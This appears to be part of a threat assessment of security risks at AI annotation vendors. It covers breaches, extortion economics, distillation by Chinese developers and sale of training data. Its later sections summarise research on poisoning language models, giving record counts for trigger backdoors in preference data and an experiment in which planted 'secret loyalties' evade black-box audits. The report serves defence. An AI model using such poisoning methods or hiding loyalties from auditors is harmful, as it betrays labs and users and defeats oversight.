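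A Mercor contractor filed the first proposed class action on 1 April, and by late April the company faced at least seven, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Some of the complaints concern Mercor's own conduct, including how it monitored workers and shared their data. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April but did not begin telling individuals which of their data the thieves had taken until 25 June, almost three months after the intruder's last day in its systems.

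On 26 August Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with cybercrime offences. Police allege that both belonged to TeamPCP, and the FBI called the younger man its leader. According to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the campaign led to the theft of more than half a million logins and left victims with repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. No court has yet tested these allegations. The alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity in July that he stopped working for TeamPCP in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that somebody else took over.

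The arrests may have weakened TeamPCP, but its methods are no harder to use. In May the group had published the code of its worm, a program that spreads by itself from one developer's packages to another's, and imitators were using it within days. On 21 October somebody compromised LiteLLM again. This time the company's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that the protections it had added after March did not prevent the attack.

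### What stolen training data is worth

Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for non-exclusive use of the Mercor data, so the seller could also sell it to others. It compares this with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor was paying contractors every day. At that rate, the price of the whole collection equals less than 16 hours of contractor pay. TechRepublic puts Mercor's payments higher, at over $2 million a day, which would reduce the equivalent to less than 12 hours.

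The data looks very cheap in this comparison because what it cost to produce is set against what a thief can ask for it, and several problems lower the thief's price. Much of what contractors produce is specific to one model, and nobody outside knows how much of it the thieves got. A buyer also can't inspect the data properly before paying or complain afterwards, and has to assume that competitors will get the same files.

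$1 million is a lot for stolen corporate data, more than ten times the price Lapsus$ set for GitHub's internal code. Both figures are asking prices, and there is no public confirmation that anyone paid either. The alleged leader of TeamPCP said he had earned about $20,000 in total from the group's activities. He had reasons to play down his income, but buyers may well never have paid most of the advertised sums.

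Extortion can pay better than resale, because the vendor has more to lose than most buyers have to gain. Let *L* be what the vendor expects to lose if the stolen files circulate. Let *q*₀ be the chance that they circulate if it refuses to pay, and *q*₁ the chance if it pays. Looking only at money, and ignoring the law and the effect on future attacks, paying makes sense if

$$\text{ransom} < (q_0 - q_1) \times L$$

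Suppose a hypothetical vendor keeps $30 million a year from one lab after paying its contractors, and sees a 20% chance of losing the lab for a year if the files get out. Its expected loss if they do, *L*, is $6 million. If paying would cut the chance that the files circulate from 90% to 50%, the vendor should be willing to pay up to $2.4 million, which is more than two non-exclusive sales would bring in at the Mercor price. If paying would cut the chance only to 80%, the limit falls to $600,000.

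A gang's reputation for keeping its word is therefore worth a lot of money, and selling non-exclusive copies destroys it. The anonymous analysis relays a claim by Lapsus$ that Mercor paid a ransom and that the group kept selling the data. The claim comes from criminals, and Mercor's published account does not mention a ransom. Vendors who believed it would still have less reason to pay the next gang. So would vendors who took Mercor's later growth as evidence that clients come back, since that lowers *L*. Lawsuits hardly affect the decision, because contractors can sue whether or not the vendor pays.

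The low resale price matters more for the labs, because a company or government that wants the data can buy it instead of breaking in. Suppose a useful set of expert answers and rubrics would cost a competing developer $50 million to produce. Paying $1 million for the stolen files would break even if there were a 2% chance that they contained that set. Kannegieter expects developers that are trying to catch up with the leading labs, especially in China, to seek out the Mercor data. A large company would have to weigh the legal risk, and a Chinese one may soon be able to order similar work from Mercor openly. An intelligence agency has fewer such worries and could buy through a middleman, keeping its own hacking tools for targets that nobody else has breached.

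A state that buys stolen data can only choose from what criminals have for sale. If it wants a particular lab's plans for its next model, it may find only passports and old support tickets. It might do better to buy access that still works and search for the plans itself. TeamPCP's contest shows that such access changes hands, and the Australian police listed selling it to other criminals among the ways the group could have made money. Hartman raises the possibility that the North Korean hackers who altered the axios package at the end of March used a login that TeamPCP had collected, though investigators had not established where the login came from. If criminals do supply states in this way, a theft that looks purely commercial could be the first part of an espionage operation, and the vendor would have no way to tell.

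### Fireworks AI and the thieves of model access

Some criminals attack AI suppliers for things other than training data. Fireworks AI runs openly available models on its own computers and sells access to them. On 6 October 2026 it found that somebody was misusing its internal logins. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers took billing information, customers' access keys and datasets. They returned on 24 October through another company that hosted some of Fireworks' machines.

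*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. Such a group steals a customer's key to a model and sells others the use of it at the customer's expense. This is easier than selling training data because buyers can test a key in seconds, keys are largely interchangeable, and there is always demand. The trade is also busy. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on a decoy they had set up to look like a poorly protected AI system.

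These thieves could also target annotation vendors. A vendor that collects models' answers on its own platform needs keys to those models, and a few of the keys may give access to unreleased models. The thieves might break in for the keys and find the training data by accident.

The Fireworks breach also spread to clients in ways that depended on what each had entrusted to it.

| Client | What the attackers reached | How |
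|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' licence details | Fireworks' valid login to a storage area that Uber had built for it |
| Notion | Chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces | Data that Fireworks held |
| Cursor | Records of coding sessions, with working passwords among them | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks |

*Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that state filings showed nearly 7,900 people affected in the Uber case by mid-November. The figure for Notion comes from *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). All three companies traced their incidents to Fireworks, but David notes that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused them all.

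Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October and the attackers read Uber's data on 7 October, but Uber did not hear from its supplier until 9 October. Uber's own alarms did not go off because the attackers were using an authorized login. A lab that gives a vendor a login to its systems could be in the same position. It would want to hear about a suspected breach within hours, before the vendor knows what happened.

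### Why criminals seldom alter labels

All of these schemes need only read access or, for ransomware, the ability to lock files, so none requires falsifying labels. Mercor has reported that its intruder downloaded data, but has not reported any tampering. This is to be expected, because criminals earn nothing from secretly changing a dataset unless somebody pays them to do it.

A criminal could make the change on commission, but the customer would have to pay a stranger for work that neither could check before the lab released its model. Criminal markets are bad at this kind of contract. Someone who wanted a chatbot to recommend a particular investment site would find it cheaper and quicker to fill the web with pages praising the site. States are the customers most likely to have the patience and money for hidden changes, and they may prefer to use their own people.

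Extortion is a more promising way to make money. A gang that had proved it could get into a vendor's systems might claim to have altered 500 records and demand money for the list, even if it had altered none. Suppose the dataset contained 100,000 comparisons and an expert charged $10 to recheck each one. Checking them all would cost $1 million and delay the lab's training, so the vendor might pay even if it suspected a bluff. A vendor can defend against this at little cost by keeping a protected copy of every delivery and comparing it by computer with the suspect version to see what changed.

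Criminals are much more likely to alter the software a vendor delivers, such as an RL environment, than the labels. If a lab ran such an environment on a machine with internet access and useful keys, a thief could do through the vendor what TeamPCP did through LiteLLM. Something similar happened after the Fireworks breach, when passwords in the exposed Cursor records led to a tampered version of a popular coding tool, which Cursor's extension marketplace served to users for about 11 hours on 29 October. A lab worried about criminals should therefore inspect vendors' code before checking their labels.

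Criminals who lock files for ransom can also destroy them by mistake. In March, the makers of the Vect ransomware announced a partnership with TeamPCP and promised to attack companies caught up in the LiteLLM campaign. Researchers at Check Point later found that a programming error makes Vect permanently destroy all but small files, according to Flare. A vendor that paid the ransom would not get its datasets back.

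### Ratings

Criminals' intent to steal from annotation vendors and extort them is high, but their intent to alter labels is low. They have already stolen data from one large vendor, Mercor, and offered it for sale at a price well above what they asked for GitHub's code. They collected keys from thousands of organisations and then chose which to use, so they probably did not set out to attack Mercor. But it was an obvious choice because it had passport scans and famous clients. Any large vendor whose keys they steal next would be an obvious choice too.

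These groups are moderately capable. The alleged leader of TeamPCP told KrebsOnSecurity that he was "nowhere close" to a skill level he was comfortable with, and the group left a lot of evidence behind. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that language models now help people like this carry out attacks they could previously only read about. But the LiteLLM attack worked only on systems that installed the new version during a short window. Companies that had pinned an older version were safe, so careful update rules would have protected a vendor.

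Opportunity is moderate too, because criminals must first find a weakness in the vendor or in something the vendor uses. LiteLLM alone had two such weaknesses in seven months.

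## States that want to copy frontier models

A state that wants its own AI industry to catch up looks for materials that would help a developer it supports train a model as good as the leading ones. This is a narrower target than that of criminals, who take whatever an annotation vendor holds and look for a buyer afterwards. Nearly all the public evidence on such states concerns Chinese developers and American vendors.

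Chinese developers are distinct from the Chinese state, but the two are hard to separate. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. But they also have ordinary commercial reasons to want good training data. An intelligence agency can break into a vendor and pass what it finds to several developers at once.

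### What a finished model does not reveal

Anyone can query a released model, but its answers reveal much less about how the developer trained it than about what it can do. For example, a rival can read the company accounts a model prepares, but it can't see the rubric that deducted points during training whenever the model booked a refund as income. Nor can it see the forty kinds of task the developer dropped because the model learned nothing from them. The rival could work out much of this itself, but it would need months of experiments. Forbes reported that ready-made data may shorten this testing for Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

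A model trained on copied answers learns to imitate them, which seldom takes it far beyond the original model. Training in an RL environment may also lead it to methods the original never used, because it makes thousands of its own attempts and learns from the ones that score well. The owner can then use the same environment on its next model. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, building an environment takes a lot of dull work, such as replicating existing websites, so labs outsource much of it.

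In a September 2026 guide, Mercor described training a version of Qwen3.5, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor was advertising its own product, and the result is weak evidence about skills outside the test. Still, it suggests that about 2,000 good tasks can noticeably improve a model that has already had extensive training.

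### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, doesn't require access to an annotation vendor. A developer only needs accounts with an American lab, or a reseller if the lab doesn't serve the developer's country.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. The same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, using intermediaries to hide where requests came from.

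DeepSeek's share was the smallest of the three, but it is the most relevant to annotation vendors. Anthropic said that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics. A developer that can use a leading model this way has less need for a vendor's human graders.

Later reports describe the same practice on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* summarises an investigation that reached a similar conclusion after examining more than 300 documents.

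In July, Washington threatened sanctions on Chinese firms after accusing Moonshot and others of copying American models. Beijing called the threats baseless and unfair, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). China's commerce ministry also said that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. Both accusations may be true, but many Chinese models are free to download, so an American company could run them on its own computers and collect their answers without opening false accounts.

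Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the two labs' logs. But the accusations are easy to believe because distillation is cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that labs charge for) at $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would cost about $480,000, less than the asking price for one copy of the stolen Mercor data.

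Distillation can't copy a model that the lab hasn't released. Labs also hide much of their models' reasoning and can close suspicious accounts. But a vendor may hold the next model's answers months before its release.

### Buying from the same vendors

Chinese developers can also simply buy training data from the vendors that serve American labs. At a 2026 machine learning conference in Seoul, sales teams from American vendors found Chinese labs with lists of data they wanted to buy, according to Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article that retells a Forbes investigation from August. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

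That averages about $83 million per lab. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts each leading AI lab's annual spending on annotation at roughly $1 billion, about twelve times as much.

The $500 million figure is poorly supported. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, citing market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers labelling in general and doesn't separate out RL environments. The known Chinese sales of individual companies add up to far less. AfterQuery, a smaller American vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, and Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them, probably less than $10 million for the quarter. The rest would have to come from Surge, Turing and other firms whose Chinese sales are unknown.

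Chinese reporting also suggests a lower total. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for high-end training data at 1–2 billion yuan (roughly $150–300 million) across all suppliers. The estimates may cover different things, since Forbes' figure includes ordinary labelling. Even so, it would be odd for six labs to spend more on American data than all of China spends on high-end data.

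Some Chinese labs may not want to buy much data. *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Lambert, 2026) describes visits to six Chinese organisations in 36 hours and reports that they preferred to build their own RL data. According to *The data industry is still immature*, the labs find bought data poor, so their researchers make many environments by hand, while ByteDance and Alibaba keep their own annotation teams. Short visits to willing hosts are limited evidence about purchasing, and a lab that builds most of its data can still spend tens of millions on the rest.

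On 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk published its own investigation naming nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes stresses that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied, so the list doesn't show that all nine sold RL environments. In the most specific claim, ChinaTalk said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting purchases by an Alibaba employee, but didn't identify what was bought.

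SemiAnalysis said it believed that Surge had sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving two of those labs' models. Surge hasn't confirmed the sales, and both Surge and AfterQuery told Forbes that they do not disclose their customers. ChinaTalk also warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military or other dangerous uses, but it did not show that any of the reported sales covered those subjects.

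*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announces a 20 November report in which the House committees took up the sales. One of the report's five findings is that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC [People's Republic of China] models". That gives the claim official weight, but the investigation was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models. The report lists three companies as providing documents and briefings, none of them an annotation vendor: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

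In early December, founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive confirmed it had such clients, said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

His figure doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 2%, because Mercor has grown so quickly. If $350 million of its first-half revenue came in the second quarter, 2% would be $7 million, or $28 million over a year. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported that sales had reached a rate of $2 billion a year by July and that Mercor expected $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. At the higher rate, the same $28 million would be 1%, so Chinese sales could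 have stayed level while their share halved.

### Are the sales a threat or a safety valve?

Scale AI reportedly walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, while its competitors went on selling. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants Washington to force the same choice on every vendor. He told the New York Post that companies that want government contracts "should not also be helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Such a rule would affect Surge, which has military clients, and Mercor, which told staff in July that it had won a federal contract.

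Critics worry mostly that buyers learn methods developed for other labs. A vendor works out how to grade accountancy tasks for one American lab, often after long arguments about what a good answer is, and then uses the same methods to make a standard package for several customers. A Chinese lab that buys the package benefits from that earlier work.

Whether reselling counts as a compromise depends on what the vendor resells. A vendor that reuses only its own skill is behaving like any consultancy with competing clients, but one that resells a dataset or rubric made for one lab without that lab's agreement has compromised the lab, even if nobody was hacked. The public accounts are vague about which is happening. Roko's Basilisk describes both standard packages made with shared methods and datasets "built for one lab and then resold". A lab can't tell which its vendor is doing unless its contract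 says who owns the rubrics and gives it some way to check.

Defenders can reply that the sales are legal and small. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, emphasised the 2% figure in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), which People's Daily Online carried. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would hurt American open-source developers, because only two or three labs are rich enough to build their own expert networks. The sales may not stay legal. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop them with powers it already has. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, would be a particularly sensitive customer because it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

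The sales also reduce the incentive to steal. As an invented example, suppose a vendor's materials would be worth $50 million to a foreign developer, which can get $35 million of that value by buying standard packages. A break-in with a 30% chance of success is worth $15 million on average to a developer that can't buy anything, but only $4.5 million to one that already has the packages. If the break-in costs $10 million, including the risk of sanctions, it makes sense only for the developer that can't buy. Anyone proposing a ban on sales should therefore expect more attempts at theft and plan for them. The ban might still be worth it if it kept the developer from getting the $35 million in value it could otherwise buy.

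China also has a growing domestic supply of training data. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reported in September to be raising about $300 million, with Alibaba as lead investor and Tencent taking part. Quality is a problem, though. Huxiu describes orders passing through so many subcontractors that only the first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. Buyers now test a supplier's data by training small models with and without it, and they blacklist suppliers whose data makes no difference. As domestic vendors improve, Chinese labs will have less reason to buy or steal American data.

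### What is left to steal

| Route | What it can provide | What it misses | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Answers and grading from released models | Unreleased models, hidden reasoning, the lab's plans | Closed accounts, sanctions |
| Lawful purchase | Standard datasets, rubrics and environments | Material confidential to one client | The price, and a possible ban |
| Theft | Anything the vendor stores | Model weights, and whatever stays on the lab's own platform | Discovery, and the work of sorting what was taken |

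Theft therefore makes the most sense for things nobody will sell: instructions written for one lab, answers from unreleased models, and an overall picture of what the lab is preparing. These interest an intelligence service more than a developer, which mostly needs tasks that improve its next model. A service could also break into the lab through the vendor, as China's APT10 allegedly did to the clients of IT providers.

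No one has publicly tied a state to the best-known exposures at annotation vendors. Investigators attribute the attack that led to the Mercor theft to a criminal group, and Scale exposed documents through its own mistake. This is weak evidence that states have stayed away, since quiet theft is easy to miss and a state may have bought what criminals stole.

### Influence without hacking

A shareholder with a board seat can normally see a company's sales by customer, forecasts and product plans without breaking any rules. At an annotation vendor, a forecast that one lab will triple its spending on biology experts would be valuable intelligence, even if the shareholder never obtained a dataset. Hovde warns that foreign investment in American annotation firms might also give competitors access to data and intellectual property.

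A larger shareholder could push for decisions that create access later, such as hiring a cheaper subcontractor in its own country, using a shared data centre, or appointing a manager it trusts to run a new office. Each could make business sense, and the vendor's security staff might never learn who suggested it. A government with power over the investor could then ask for whatever access the arrangement provides. US officials can review and block some foreign investments, but a minority stake held through several funds is harder to trace to its real owner.

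Clients can have influence without owning shares. A vendor that depends on one customer will hesitate to refuse its requests. These can start innocently, with the customer asking for a project manager who has worked on similar data. Then it asks for the same quality standard as "the leading labs", and later for advice on which tasks proved useless. The manager can answer these requests without copying a file, and may not notice when they go from sharing general experience to revealing another client's secrets.

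Revenue share can understate how much a vendor depends on a customer. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter, according to 茄子, because most of its revenue goes to contractors. Resold datasets cost little to deliver a second time. A customer that supplies 2% of Mercor's revenue, but buys mainly resold data at an assumed 80% margin, would supply nearly 5% of its gross profit. That isn't enough to control Mercor, where American labs have far more power. The $50 million AfterQuery gets from Chinese customers could matter much more to that company. Appen, an Australian vendor, is also worth watching. Palazzolo reports on its work for Chinese developers in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

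The Information reports that Mercor plans to seek more Chinese clients from an Asian office, which makes it more urgent to keep projects separate. A lab could ask that nobody who works on its projects also serve a foreign competitor, and that the vendor tell it about new investors. If the vendor resists these terms, the lab at least learns how much the vendor values its other customers.

### Ratings

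States that want to copy frontier models have moderate intent to break into an annotation vendor. Their motive is plain, and China's hackers have allegedly stolen from IT providers that held similar secrets. But a developer can get much of what it needs through distillation and lawful purchase, at lower risk. Intent would be high for a vendor that handles a lab's unreleased models or has logins to the lab's systems, and it could rise for vendors generally if Washington blocked distillation and lawful purchase.

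These states are highly capable. The intelligence services behind the SolarWinds and Cloud Hopper attacks breached companies with larger security teams than most annotation vendors have, and a state-backed developer would know how to use the stolen datasets.

A state that relies on hacking has moderate opportunity, since it must find a weakness in the vendor or one of its suppliers. Opportunity is higher for a state that can place its own people among the contractors, as North Korea has done with remote workers at other companies.

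## States that want to change how a model behaves

A state might alter a vendor's data to delay a rival's AI programme, to give a model a hidden behaviour that only the state can trigger, or to make a model tell the public what the state wants it to hear. These goals require very different amounts of tampering. The state could also achieve some of them easily without going through the vendor, but has almost no alternative for others.

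### Slowing a rival's programme

The best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang. A state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would endanger every other state if it lost control of the system, and might be able to dominate them if it didn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, by covertly spoiling training runs or physically damaging the infrastructure.

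*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage alone could make every power hold back, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation did in the Cold War, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the central claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

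Wang was chief executive of Scale AI at the time, as McKay mentions in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. The head of a large annotation vendor had therefore endorsed a prediction that states would try to ruin training runs. This is weak evidence that vendors are targets, because the argument concerns whole AI projects, and a state that wanted to stop one would probably consider attacking data centres before labels.

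Most objections concern whether the threat would keep the peace. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only while states can see into each other's projects and have good ways to damage them. Labs' security would have to be strong enough to keep out non-state groups but weak enough to let rival governments in. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also notes that a rival's progress is hard to see. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that both sides must believe the threat is real. It argues that better chips and algorithms would probably make the balance temporary, and that the balance could end in nuclear escalation. It argues that an unrestrained race raises the risk of nuclear war too, but doesn't settle which of the two nuclear risks is greater.

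False labels would make a poor threat in any case, because a rival has to know about a threat to be deterred by it, and false labels stop working once they are discovered. They would suit a state that had given up on deterrence and just wanted to delay a rival without risking war.

Such a state would find it hard to damage a whole model through a vendor. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker may have to add a large set of poisoned preferences to mislead training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments that added gibberish or text that switched language during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The damage depended on the model's size and how far training had progressed, and a saboteur at a vendor may not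 know either.

General damage is also the easiest kind to notice. If a batch of bought data makes a model's test scores fall, the lab can drop the batch, with a delay of a few weeks. An attacker could cause a similar delay with less effort by locking the vendor's files.

### A model with a hidden loyalty

A backdoor usually ties one trigger to one behaviour. A secret loyalty is broader and leads a model to favour a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites an argument by Davidson and colleagues that loyalties to the leaders of institutions are a key risk factor for coups carried out with AI. A foreign intelligence service could use a secret loyalty for more routine purposes, such as making a model leave small flaws in the code it writes for a defence ministry or omit the best option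 from a negotiator's briefing.

Lamerton and Roger built what they call the first test models with a narrow version of such a loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, a user with extreme views was considering an act that would benefit a particular politician, and the model encouraged it. In the others, the user didn't have extreme views or the act would benefit a different politician, and the model refused.

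At all three sizes, the trained models encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations that included the extreme views and were about the target politician. They did so at most once in 40 conversations without the extreme views, and at most once in 100 about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger tried five methods of questioning the models, and none exposed the loyalty until the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best result on any model was 17%. An auditor who knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty, but not whom it served, still found nothing. A lab can't ask about every politician, company and government that might benefit.

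Reading the training data worked much better than testing the finished model, so a lab that inspects the data it receives is more likely to catch poisoning. When another language model rated samples of the data for concern, it picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the total, although its precision fell as their share fell. But these conversations urged people towards violence. Data that instilled a loyalty affecting only a few judgements, and only slightly, would be much harder to spot.

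The amount of data is probably the larger obstacle. Models learned an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger after fewer than 1,000 examples. In the tests with diluted data, the models processed poisoned conversations about 48,000 times and showed the loyalty in 55–65% of trials. The researchers chose that number in advance, so fewer might be enough, but they also report that models learned the loyalty more slowly than the backdoor. One contractor could not write tens of thousands of conversations by hand, so a saboteur would need to control bulk deliveries.

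The experiment also started with finished models and added the loyalty last, so it can't show whether a loyalty added earlier would survive the rest of a frontier lab's training.

### An annotator with a secret trigger

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who closely resembles a vendor's contractor. The hypothetical annotator writes harmful requests that contain a secret trigger, then marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one, so that the trained model refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. The researchers used no real annotators and instead altered a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic. They used the altered data to train versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

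The researchers corrupted the reward model by altering only 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 records. Before the tampering, the model scored the safer answer higher about 75% of the time. Afterward, this fell to 44% when the trigger was present. The model remained accurate on ordinary requests, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem.

Getting the behaviour into the final model was much harder and required tampering with about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100 records. In the last stage of training, the main model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator influences the main model only indirectly. Less tampering was enough when the attacker kept to one harmful topic or the model trained for more passes over the data. The experiment assumed that the lab would reuse the annotator's requests in the last stage. Rando and Tramèr mention the simple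 precaution of having one person write the request and another judge the answers.

Ordinary quality checks would help too. If each altered record has a 97.5% chance of passing review, as assumed earlier, reviewers would on average notice about five of the 212 records and 53 of the 2,100. They might put five bad labels down to carelessness if nobody compared them, but would find it much harder to explain 53 that all involved the same odd phrase.

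### Whether larger datasets need more bad examples

A finding of "5%" is hard to apply to a frontier lab without knowing whether the amount of tampering has to grow with the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this for pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish into the training data. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

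The backdoor was deliberately simple, since the model only had to produce nonsense when the trigger appeared. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage in which labs use example answers from vendors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

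A large lab's exposure depends heavily on whether a saboteur must falsify a certain share of its preference data or only a certain number of comparisons. If Rando and Tramèr's result depends on the share, a saboteur would have to falsify 50,000 comparisons in a set of a million. If it depends on the number, about 2,100 might be enough, or one in 470. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of tampering after pretraining did not test how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

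### What later training removes

A frontier lab trains a model in stages, and a later stage may remove a backdoor planted in an earlier one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, or about 90 examples, and the backdoor's trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. After further training on unpoisoned preference data, it almost never worked.

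The backdoor came back when the researchers tampered with both the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs. Under direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model, adding about 22 bad fine-tuning examples and falsifying 1% or less of the preference pairs was enough for nearly 100% success. With a reward model, neither kind of tampering worked alone, even when 5% of the pairs were falsified, but the two together did.

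If a lab buys both its example answers and its comparisons from one vendor, a single intruder could reach the data for both training stages. Buying them from different vendors would make the attacker break in twice. Rando and Tramèr also put altered data into both stages, which may help explain their attack's success, although they reported that the attack did not require this.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning, then trained the model on 10,000 preference examples from mathematics. The second round of training weakened the attack, but it still succeeded more than half the time, and the model lost some of its ability. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports limited success for poisoning through DPO, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. After training, the two models rated the attacker's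 answer above the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but a model won't necessarily write the answer it rates higher.

None of these experiments closely resembles a frontier lab's full training. The models are small, and the researchers tested at most three stages on a few public datasets, whereas a lab mixes data from several vendors, filters it and adds its own safety training. Sanderson and colleagues also left out GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that they consider robust to false preferences in the setting they studied. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training.

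The experiments could therefore overstate the danger, but they could also understate it. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor. In the main experiments, researchers altered text and preferences, while a saboteur at a vendor might be able to alter a scoring script.

### Political answers and the Pravda network

A state can tilt a model's political answers without using a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make models mention a chosen subject, such as Pfizer or refugees, more often and in a flattering or hostile way. They added artificial preference pairs equal to 1% of one public dataset (3,500 pairs) and about 5% of another. In 80–95% of cases, the reward models then favoured the planted kind of answer over the one people had originally preferred. In most experiments, one round of training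 at least doubled how often the final model gave such answers.

The planted answers looked much like honest ones, which made them hard to filter out. Training the reward model and the main model on separate data weakened the effect. The models were small and are now old, and doubling how often a rare kind of answer appears may still leave it rare. A contractor who writes example answers could attempt something similar, but a government can much more easily publish text and wait for models to read it.

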